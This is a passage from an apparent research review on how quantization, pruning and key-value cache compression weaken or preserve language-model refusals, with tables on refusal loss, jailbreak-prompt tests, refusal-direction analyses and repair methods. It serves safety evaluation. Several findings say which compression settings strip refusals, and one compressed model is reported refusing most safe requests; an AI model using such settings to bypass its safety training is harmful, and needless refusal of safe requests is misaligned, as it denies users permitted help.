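| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
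| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies met the definition, compared with two of the 34 compressed GGUF copies. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

Refusal rates changed little in the milder GGUF formats. Across the 22 copies at about four bits or more, the rate, as scored by another language model, changed by at most 2.7 points in either direction. The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K. Kadadekar still advises against approving all four-bit GGUF copies without testing them, because one of the six four-bit copies failed the study's wider set of safety checks.

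Quality scores did not help predict which copies would fail. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each correlation is weak evidence because it is based on at most nine versions of a model, but the results do not support using quality scores in place of a safety test.

### How much of the fall is real?

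The largest falls probably overstate the damage. They appear to come from phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that". When Kadadekar used a language model as the judge, the largest change among the GPTQ copies was 51 points instead of 68. For Q3_K_S, the largest change measured by the judge was 8.2 points, so Llama 3.2 1B wouldn't have reached the 10-point threshold. That result is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's statement that none of the ten cases changed category when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled the replies.

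Phrase matching is especially unreliable when compression changes how a model words its refusals. The copies that lost the most refusals also gave longer refusals with more varied openings. A list of stock phrases would miss many of these. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which seems to belong to the same project, the GPTQ copy of Phi-2 refused 3.2% of requests according to phrase matching but 41.9% according to a judge. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 137* reports overall agreement of 0.147 between the two methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

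Judges also make mistakes. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, labelled 800 replies by hand to check a judge. For Qwen2.5 3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Many of the disagreements were about replies that hit the length limit just as the model was starting to comply. The choice of labels changed the estimated effect of quantization on this model from 6.2 points to 19.4, but not its sign.

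An audit could also count a model as unsafe when its output is merely incoherent. A garbled reply is neither a refusal nor a useful answer to a dangerous question, but Kadadekar's judge had to choose between refusal and compliance. Kaya excluded one GPTQ copy that was so badly broken that it gave each token of a reference text, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of its original probability.

Perhaps the most serious weakness of the AWQ and GPTQ results is that Kadadekar seems to compare them with baselines from the GGUF series. Those baselines ran in a program called Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. Chat models expect special markers around the user's message, and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that leaving out the expected format can work as a jailbreak. If the programs formatted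 the prompts differently, refusals could have fallen even if rounding had no effect. That might also explain why Llama 3.2 1B's quality rose by more than 8 points, which is surprising for four-bit compression. Running the same uncompressed model in each program would settle the question, but Kadadekar doesn't describe such a test.

Kaya's results for one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B, add to the doubt. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ copies fell by more than 20 points. Kaya's AWQ copy complied with harmful requests about as often as the original (+1.0 points, within the margin of error), and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and different implementations of both methods, so they could both be right about the copies they tested. If so, the name of the method is a poor predictor of what happens to refusals. *Investigating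 the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev and colleagues, 2025) covered 66 quantized models and, according to Kaya, found no method that was consistently the safest.

### Models that kept refusing, or refused more

Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, compressed with the default four-bit rounding in a program for Apple computers. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, became more cautious. The original complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals, and the four-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

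Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction, but only in an artificial test where Kaya forced the first eight tokens of each reply to be the start of a compliant answer. In that test, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. When the model generated its own opening, its behaviour didn't change significantly. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar mixture in a larger sample. They tested nine models at full precision, eight bits and four bits, and at six sampling temperatures, for a total of about 322,000 replies. A group of six models judged the replies. Four-bit quantization kept the success rate of harmful requests the same or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was in SmolLM3 3B, which was already the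 weakest, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The four-bit copies all used AWQ, the format that did so badly in Kadadekar's audit. (The eight-bit copies used GPTQ, so the study can't fully separate the number of bits from the method.)

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of the next token is. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. If the only options are a refusing token and a complying one, and the refusing token's logit is higher by 1, the model never complies at temperature 0, but it complies 12% of the time at 0.5 and 27% of the time at 1. If the gap were 4 logits, it would comply less than 2% of the time even at temperature 1.

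Prasad and Pal found that temperature was a bigger risk than quantization. At temperature 1, their measure of how often a model's decision flips reached 53% for vulnerable models, even though average success rates often changed little. Combining quantization with high temperature mostly did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. These audits usually test a single reply per prompt at temperature 0, which gives an incomplete picture of how a model behaves in use.

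In some models, general ability fell further than refusal. *QuantiBias* tested Qwen3.6 27B at several levels of precision, and the compressed versions all refused 98% of openly harmful requests. At the lowest level, about 1.1 bits per weight, the score on a knowledge test fell from 0.952 to 0.877. That version was specially built for very low precision, so it is weak evidence about ordinary rounding. But a conventional version at 2.8 bits refused just as often.

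Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found both patterns in one study. They left the weights unchanged and quantized the key-value cache, where a model stores information about earlier tokens while it writes. With a four-bit cache, Mistral 7B answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. With a three-bit cache, Llama 3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose to 31.

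When compressed to two bits, a 9-billion-parameter version of Yi refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. The model seems to have lost much of its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Audits need to include both kinds, because a test using only unsafe requests would have missed the rise in refusals of safe ones.

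Larger models are only partly protected. With a four-bit cache, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model avoided the losses of the 7B version, but with a two-bit cache, Qwen2.5 72B lost 98.4% of its refusals. Among models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Hua and colleagues found that larger ones did not consistently give more stable answers about social groups. Most refusal audits use models at the small end of this range, so their results may not apply to the largest models.

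### Confidence and admissions of ignorance

There is much less evidence on uncertainty than on refusal. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence can be either the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in words. Most of the available figures for compressed models are for the assigned probability, and few of them compare it with accuracy.

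Hua and colleagues measured how widely 10 models and their 50 quantized versions spread probability over the possible answers. The overall distribution hardly changed, although the uncertainty on individual questions went up or down. This doesn't show that the models stayed calibrated. A model that is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right is well calibrated. If it is just as confident after compression but gets only 70 right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, even though its spread of probabilities hasn't changed.

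Marcuzzi and colleagues found such a loss of accuracy when three-bit AWQ cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.1% to 42.6%. To stay calibrated, the model would have had to become much less confident. Quantization did lower the probability that models gave to the sentences in the study's bias tests, but that isn't the same as having less confidence in a wrong answer.

Kadadekar found that changes in confidence could not identify the copies that had lost refusals. Their correlations with a score for changed refusal wording were all below 0.09. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* reports that AWQ lowered models' confidence in the first token of their reply while GPTQ raised it, yet both formats produced copies with far fewer refusals. Evidently, a model can lose refusals without a general change in its confidence.

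There is slightly more evidence on abstention, or declining to pick an answer. Some tests of social bias include questions that the given text doesn't answer, where the right choice is "can't be determined" or something similar:

- On one such test, SocialStigmaQA, the models in Hua and colleagues' study chose to abstain with near certainty, and quantization changed fewer than 1% of their answers.
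- On another, BBQ, Qwen3.6 27B kept an accuracy of about 97% at every compressed level in *QuantiBias*. The same paper cites earlier work in which three-bit quantization turned 6 to 21% of previously unbiased answers on BBQ into stereotyped ones.
- Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization raised the share of questions that models left unanswered. Some of these may be failures to produce a usable answer rather than deliberate abstentions.

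The results of these tests depend heavily on the scoring method. Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed options instead of having the model write an answer, and on BBQ their models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined" even before compression. The typical uncertainty score was 0.63, which is what an even split between the other two options would give (log 2 / log 3). Since there was almost no abstention for compression to reduce, these results don't show whether abstention is fragile.

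All three tests either list abstention as an answer option or expect it because the text provided is incomplete. A more relevant experiment would use questions about obscure people and events to check whether a compressed model still outputs "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Published results of this kind are hard to find.

### A fall in refusals without any rare features

Small decision margins could explain even a real fall in refusals, and a simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let *m* be the amount by which refusing leads complying in the original model, and suppose compression adds random noise to that lead with standard deviation σ. The chance that the decision flips is

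$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain value. With noise of 1, the results are:

| Margin | Decisions that flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.003% |

Under the formula, which doesn't include a firing rate, compression removes about one refusal in six and almost none of the correct answers to ordinary questions if the refusals lead by 1 and the correct answers lead by 4.

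The formula also explains why damage can appear suddenly. Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise. For a margin of 4, doubling the noise from 1 to 2 raises the share of flipped decisions from 0.003% to 2.3%, an increase of about 700-fold.

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues explained changed answers by their margins, according to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), and later tests mostly support this explanation. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied the same formula to reward models, which score other models' answers. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the noise. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that the 16.3% of questions on which one model was least sure accounted for 86 to 100% of its changed decisions, depending on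 the format. Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, and more of the models' answers then changed.

These studies mostly concern choices between fixed options. For refusals, Kaya cites Razan and Shivam, who found that a model's weakest refusals were the ones that broke, although more broke than random noise would predict. *QuantiBias* suggests that refusals of openly harmful requests survive because safety training gives them wide margins. If so, the greater risk is with borderline requests and jailbreaks, which the original model only just refuses.

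Random noise can't be the whole explanation, however. As the noise grows, the share of flipped decisions approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals with a three-bit cache and 91.8% with a two-bit one. Such a large loss requires a shift *b* that pushes many decisions in the same direction:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m+b}{\sigma}\right)$$

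With a margin of 4 and noise of 1, a shift of −5.4 would flip 92% of refusals. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found both a downward shift and growing noise when it quantized a small model built for making decisions.

A shift can arise because each compressed copy has one fixed set of weight errors, which affects every prompt. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors of the same size to the original models. Kaya shuffled the real rounding errors within small groups of weights in some versions and replaced them with random numbers in others. The table shows the change in compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points. The Qwen figures come from the test with a forced opening.

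| Error added to the weights | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real four-bit rounding | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |

The average effects of artificial errors are close to zero. Reversing the real error seems to reverse its effect, though neither reversed result is significant on its own. In Llama, half the real error lowered compliance by 5.8 points and barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary replies.

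This counts against the rare-firing hypothesis, at least for these two models. If refusal depended on features that break easily, artificial errors of the same size should usually have reduced refusals too, but on average they didn't. However, six artificial errors per model is a small sample, and the individual results for Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

A fall in refusals could also have other causes. Rounding may erase the small weight changes made by safety training, or harmful prompts may produce activations of the size that Chang and colleagues linked to larger errors.

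### The missing control

None of these audits compares refusal with a harmless behaviour that the same model shows equally rarely, so they can't show whether rarity matters. Their tests of general quality can't serve as that comparison, because they mostly measure abilities that the model uses all the time. Xu and colleagues included a test of following formatting instructions, but such instructions are presumably much more common than harmful requests.

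Researchers could create the control by teaching the model two harmless habits in the same training stage that teaches it to refuse. The model could learn to open its reply with one particular sentence when someone asks about beekeeping and a different one when someone asks for a list. Like refusal, both habits depend on the first few tokens of the reply. Requests about beekeeping would be about as rare as harmful ones, while requests for lists would be common.

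The researchers would need to match the three behaviours on everything except rarity. Before compression, each opening should lead its closest alternative by about the same margin. The behaviours should also have similar numbers of training examples, since one trained on fewer examples may be weaker for that reason alone. The researchers could use an SAE trained on chat logs to confirm that the features for beekeeping and refusal fire less often than those for lists. After compression, they would test each behaviour on the same number of prompts, so that the estimates for the rare ones aren't noisier.

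If refusals fell, the two harmless habits would help to show why:

| Cause of the fall in refusals | Beekeeping opening (rare) | List opening (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Low firing rate | Falls too | Holds |
| Small margin | Falls too | Falls too |
| Erased small updates | Falls too | Falls too |
| Something specific to safety | Holds | Holds |

A second round with wider margins could separate the two middle rows. If margins are the cause, all three behaviours should become more robust, even when training changes the weights no more than before. The experiment should also cover several rare topics, several compressed copies of each model, and artificial errors like Kaya's. Otherwise one unlucky set of rounding errors could be mistaken for a general weakness of rare behaviours.

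## Experiments on the refusal mechanism, and attempts to protect it

Because a drop in refusals doesn't show which part of a model failed, some researchers have looked inside compressed models for the refusal direction or the components behind refusal. Others have changed the compression method to preserve refusals, which gives a rough causal test of what compression damages.

### The refusal direction after compression

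Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and searched each copy for a refusal direction. They computed candidate directions at every layer and at several token positions after the request, then kept the one that worked best both at stopping the model from refusing harmful requests when removed and at making it refuse harmless ones when added.

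A single direction passed both tests in every copy. Its source (the layer and token position where the best candidate appeared) stayed the same in all four quantized copies but changed in four of the five pruned ones. The table shows the pruned copies, each with half its weights deleted. The harder prompts are harmful requests altered to get around refusals.

| Model | Pruning | Source | Cosine with original direction | Failures, plain prompts | Failures, harder prompts |
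|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | – | – | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | Magnitude | Moved | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, general data | Moved | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 | Wanda, safety data | Moved | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3 | None | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, general data | Stayed | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3 | Wanda, safety data | Moved | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |

In the quantized copies, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning harms safety more than quantization because it changes this direction. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning and Wanda with safety data changed the direction by almost the same amount, but the failure rates on plain prompts were 60% and 17%, respectively. In both models, calibrating Wanda on safety data changed the direction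 more than calibrating it on general data did, yet the model failed less often on harder prompts. The study reports no failure rates for the quantized copies.

The low cosines are hard to interpret because the directions being compared come from different places in the network. After magnitude pruning, the best direction in Llama 2 came from layer 12, while the original came from layer 14 and a different token. Two such directions might differ as much even in the uncompressed model. In the only pruned copy where the best direction came from the same layer and token as the original, the cosine was 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees. Pruning probably rotates the direction more than quantization does, but by less than the lowest cosines suggest.

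There are also reasons to be cautious about the 60% failure rate. Chhabra and Khalili counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, including garbled text. The plain prompts also lacked the formatting tokens that normally surround a user's message. In another test, which apparently included those tokens, the failure rate was 0.6% before magnitude pruning and only 1% after. Llama 2 may refuse by a narrower margin without its usual format, in which case pruning would change more of its decisions.

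### Calibrating on harmful requests

Wanda discounts inputs that are rare in its calibration text, so adding harmful requests to that text should help it preserve refusals. Chhabra and Khalili tested this by running Wanda with two calibration sets, one of general instructions with no safety-related prompts and one of harmful requests with Llama 2's refusals.

On plain prompts, choosing safety data over general data made no difference in Llama 2 and changed only three replies in 100 in Llama 3. On the harder prompts, safety data lowered the failure rate from 24% to 13% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama 3. It also lowered the failure rate on two other difficult tests in both models. With about 100 test prompts, each of these six differences is borderline on its own, but all are in the same direction. Average accuracy over five general tasks was only slightly lower with safety data than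 with general data, by 1.7 points in Llama 2 and 0.3 points in Llama 3.

This experiment is some of the better evidence that rarity in the calibration text matters, because it changed how often harm and refusal features fired in that text. It doesn't show that those features are rare in ordinary use. The safety examples contained whole refusals, so they also raised the scores of common features that help write refusals. The calibration and test requests came from the same collection, which may have made the benefit look larger.

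### Turning the direction back up

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by editing the matrices through which one layer writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r\, r^\top W$$

Here *r* is the refusal direction of the original model and α is a small number, 0.01 or 0.02. If the old matrix produced the output *y*, the new one produces *y* + α*r*(*r* · *y*). The part of the output along *r* is therefore multiplied by

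$$1 + \alpha \lVert r \rVert^2$$

and everything at a right angle to *r* stays the same. With α = 0.02 and a direction of length 5, for example, the refusal signal from that layer grows by half.

The repair cut most failure rates by 10% to 41% in relative terms, but magnitude-pruned Llama 2 still failed on about 48% of plain prompts, three times the original rate. Scores on the general tasks changed by at most two points. The edited matrices lose their zeros, so the layer no longer benefits from pruning.

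A stronger refusal signal would presumably make an undamaged model refuse more too, so the repair's success doesn't show that pruning had weakened this signal. The general tasks wouldn't show whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests more often. Amplifying a random direction by the same amount would have been a useful control.

### A preserved direction is no guarantee

*Mechanistic Safety Probing Under Quantization* (Banterhearts, Technical Report 146, 2026) looked for the refusal direction in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies from Kadadekar's audit. It compared the direction in each copy with the one in the original at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 for every copy, including those that had apparently lost more than half their refusals.

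If those losses are real, preserving the direction isn't enough to preserve refusal. A cosine doesn't measure the size of the signal, and an average over 100 prompts can stay the same while individual requests cross the boundary between refusal and compliance. Compressing the input can weaken the signal in a similar way. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that models refused less when a prompt was replaced with a compact encoding, even though the encoding preserved its content well. They traced this to weaker activation along a direction the model had learned. But if some of Kadadekar's losses came from differences in prompt formatting, the direction's survival would be unsurprising.

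Banterhearts also measured the error in "safety neurons", the 5% whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their average error was 1.40 times that of other neurons. This difference could come from activation size, because neurons chosen for large differences probably have large activations in general. For example, an error of 0.14 on an activation of 2 is 7%, while an error of 0.10 on an activation of 1 is 10%. The safety neurons could therefore have a larger absolute error but a smaller relative one. Comparing them with other neurons of the same typical activation would show whether they are more fragile.

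The error ratio didn't identify the copies that lost refusals, but the comparison was very weak. Only two of the 11 copies, both of them versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, counted as unaffected, and Kadadekar found that these had lost refusals too.

### Rotated features and changed circuits

Elluru and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on two models at once, to compare the original and compressed image encoders. Each crosscoder feature has one direction in the original model and another in the compressed one, so features don't need to be matched between separate dictionaries.

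| Model | Compression | Features shared by both versions | Average cosine of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA | Wanda, 50% | 98% | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA | INT4 | 64% | 0.69 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Wanda, 50% | 92% | 0.47 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | INT4 | 76% | 0.73 |

Pruning kept nearly all the features but rotated many of them, which resembles what happened to the refusal direction in the pruned Llama models. Quantization replaced more features, but those it kept stayed closer to their original directions. Pruning also reduced accuracy more. On questions about text in images, for instance, BLIP-VQA's accuracy fell from 28.5% to 22.7% with Wanda pruning and to 26.7% with INT4 quantization.

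The dictionaries were too poorly trained for the exact percentages to mean much. The smallest had 3,072 features, but Elluru and colleagues trained it on only about 470 examples, and between 24% and 86% of the features in their dictionaries never fired. The examples were questions about the colour and size of objects, so this part of the study provides no evidence about refusal features.

The study also used activation patching to rank components by importance. The 25 most important components overlapped about equally with the original set under both methods (72% to 80%). The 25 least important overlapped far less under INT4 (12% to 16%) than under Wanda (44% to 56%). Elluru and colleagues interpret this to mean that quantized models use new circuits. However, very small errors can change the ranking of components that barely matter, so the low overlap is weak evidence for this interpretation.

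### The drop between 30% and 50% sparsity

To study refusals, Elluru and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 13B on harmful text and images. A judge model sorted the replies into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. The last column of the table below is calculated from the first and third.

| Compression | Refused | Incoherent | Complied | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
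| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| Four-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

Refusals fell sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity, mainly because the model stopped writing coherent text. It complied with fewer harmful requests at 50% sparsity than before pruning. Among coherent replies, the share of refusals fell steadily from 39% to 28%. Phrase matching would have counted most of the garbled replies as a loss of safety.

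### No small set of critical components

Elluru and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce refusals. The projector, which passes image information to the language model, scored highest in activation patching, followed by attention and feed-forward parts in the middle layers. If refusal depended on a small circuit of these parts, damaging them should impair refusal more than damaging other parts.

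To test this, the researchers pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-scoring components. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests, down from 39.0% originally. Pruning 30 random components instead gave almost the same result, an average of 32.6% over ten trials. Pruning only the projector, the supposed key component, lowered refusals the least, to 35.8%. Pruning the 51 components outside the top 30 did more harm. The model refused only 27.7% of requests and 12.6% of its replies were incoherent, though this also removed more weights.

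Activation patching can show that a component carries information that influences refusal, but the model may have other ways of passing on the same information. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that refusal depends on a small circuit of whole components that all have to stay intact. It doesn't contradict the experiments in which removing a few per cent of chosen neurons badly weakened safety, because Wanda keeps the highest-scoring half of each component's weights, and a small group of important neurons could survive inside each of the 30 components.

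The test was also less sensitive than it looks. The 30 random components came from only 81, so on average they would include about 11 of the supposedly critical ones. The model also refused only 39% of harmful requests to begin with, so it may not have a well-developed refusal circuit.

The rare-firing hypothesis doesn't strictly require refusal to depend on a small circuit, because how often a behaviour's features fire is separate from how much of the network the behaviour occupies. But if refusal is spread out, compression can cause a large loss of refusals only by damaging many parts of the network or shifting them in the same direction.

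### Refusal in the attention cache

Models apparently differ in how widely refusal is spread across their layers. Xu and colleagues quantized only the key-value cache, not the weights. They rounded the cache of one layer at a time to three bits and counted the refusals that turned into compliance. In Qwen2.5 7B, rounding the first layer's cache alone eliminated 68.8% of refusals. In Yi 1.5 9B, rounding any single layer's cache eliminated at most 23.5%, but for 33 of the 48 layers it eliminated over 10%.

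*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou's summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes this as a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal. It attributes a model's place on the spectrum to its post-training recipe and not to its architecture, though the longer version of the work calls the property its diagnostic measures "architecture-level". The comparison can't really establish that the recipe is responsible, because the models differ in both recipe and architecture. Giving one base model two different kinds of safety training would be a better test.

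The diagnostic is based on how the quantizer sets its grid. Keys and values are vectors, and each of their dimensions is a channel. A few outlier channels have a much wider range than the rest. If a whole layer shares one grid, the widest range *R* determines the step, which at *b* bits is $R/(2^b-1)$. Giving a channel with range $R_c$ its own grid reduces its average squared error by the fraction

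$$1 - \frac{R_c^2}{R^2}$$

Suppose the widest channel has a range of 60 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 4. At three bits, the shared step is 60 / 7, or about 8.6, so the refusal channel's range fits inside a single step and its signal is lost. Giving the refusal channel its own grid cuts the step to 0.57 and the squared error by 99.6%. But if the refusal channel is an outlier with a range of 57, its own grid reduces the error by only about 10%.

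Xu and colleagues use this to define three ways in which refusal can fail:

- **Outlier-crushes-safety:** refusal depends on narrow channels, which lose their signal because outliers stretch the shared grid. Finer grids should fix this.
- **Outlier-as-safety:** refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so finer grids help little. Keeping the critical layers at 16 bits is the recommended repair.
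- **Multi-layer dilution:** many layers each lose a little, so repairing one or two isn't enough.

The study classifies a model by how much of the loss of refusals disappears when every channel in the most sensitive layer gets its own grid. This figure ranged from 50% to 100% across the 11 models. It should be below 30% in a pure case of outlier-as-safety, so none of the models was one.

The repairs worked well in some models. "Finer grids" below means one grid for every 64 channels.

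| Model | Bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | Finer grids | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3 | Finer grids | 19.9% | 5.4% | about 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | Finer grids | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |

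Xu and colleagues report recovering up to 97% of the lost alignment. In the eight models with a substantial loss, recovery ranged from 52% to 98%. They didn't always follow their own rule for choosing a repair, which would have meant combining both repairs for Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, so how well the rule predicts the right repair is less clear than it sounds.

In a control test on Qwen2.5 7B, protecting two other layers, chosen by how much attention they receive, left the loss at 88.9%, so the choice of layers matters a great deal. But the whole model was failing, not only its refusals. At six bits, its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold, and its score on following formatting instructions had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral 7B is better evidence about safety because its perplexity had barely changed. Finer grids recovered about half of its lost refusals, more than keeping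 any tested set of layers at 16 bits did.

The same problem occurs in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with a standard eight-bit floating-point cache. That is about 150 times as many as Xu and colleagues found with evenly spaced eight-bit rounding.

### Weak on average, or weak when active?

Xu and colleagues offer a general explanation for why refusals can fail while perplexity holds. They write the ratio of signal to noise in the refusal directions as

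$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}$$

where α is the energy per dimension in the refusal directions, divided by the average over all dimensions. (Energy here means squared activation.) If α were between 0.001 and 0.01, refusal would be 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive to noise than the activations as a whole. Those values are what it would take to explain the results, though, and the argument assumes them.

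This comes close to the rare-firing hypothesis, because a direction can have low average energy either by being weak or by being rarely active. The rare feature in the earlier Wanda example has an average energy of only 0.01, but when it fires, its activation is 10 and its energy is 100. Noise with an average energy of 1 has a hundred times the feature's energy on average, but only a hundredth of it when the feature fires, so a rare signal like that would survive. Low average energy therefore makes refusal fragile only if the signal is also weak on harmful requests.

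The fault may also lie outside the features for harm. In eight of nine models, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage. Keys determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, so a model could miss the harmful part of a request that it would otherwise have recognised as harmful.

### Preserving what safety training changed

Alignment-aware quantization is designed for the possibility that rounding erases the small changes made by later training. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, rounded both weights and activations to four bits. Before rounding, they rescaled and rotated the activations, and adjusted the weights to match, so that the full-precision output stayed the same. They chose these transformations by minimising

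$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}}) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{quant}})$$

The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions towards those of the finished chat model. The second pushes them away from those of the base model, which has had no safety training. Each term covers only 500 tokens of the vocabulary, and the second uses the tokens on which the two reference models disagree most.

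Without that restriction, the loss raises or lowers each token's probability according to the weight $p_{\text{tuned}} - \alpha\, p_{\text{base}}$. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a refusing token from 10% to 60% and lowered that of a complying token from 70% to 20%. With α = 0.75, the value used in the study, the refusing token gets a weight of 0.60 − 0.075 = 0.525 and the complying token gets 0.20 − 0.525 = −0.325.

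The fairest baselines use the same transformations but optimise them for general accuracy. These are the scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety:

| Model | Before quantization | Best baseline | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The gains of 0.3 to 2.1 points came with slightly higher perplexity, for example 8.41 instead of 8.28 in Llama 3.1. The method also requires access to the base model. The gains may be overestimates, because the best settings for Llama 3.1 scored about one to two points above most neighbouring settings, and Wee and colleagues do not report using separate data to choose them.

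SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusals. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) found that GPTQ cut Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench score from 76.5% to 34.7% but raised the share of harmful replies to two sets of English requests by only 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points.

Wee and colleagues optimised the transformations on 128 passages from Wikipedia, without any safety data. A feature that activates only on dangerous requests would hardly have been active in those passages, so whatever the method preserved must have been active in ordinary text. This fits the account based on small updates better than the rare-firing hypothesis, but the evidence is weak because the gains were small and measured on a multiple-choice test.

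### Safety losses in other languages

Quantization seems to weaken safety more in languages other than English. Al Hakim and colleagues gave three models harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic and measured the share of safe replies. The last column shows the results with their repair, described below.

| Model | Language | Original | GPTQ | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
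| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 83.3% | 78.7% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 15.2% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 15.3% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
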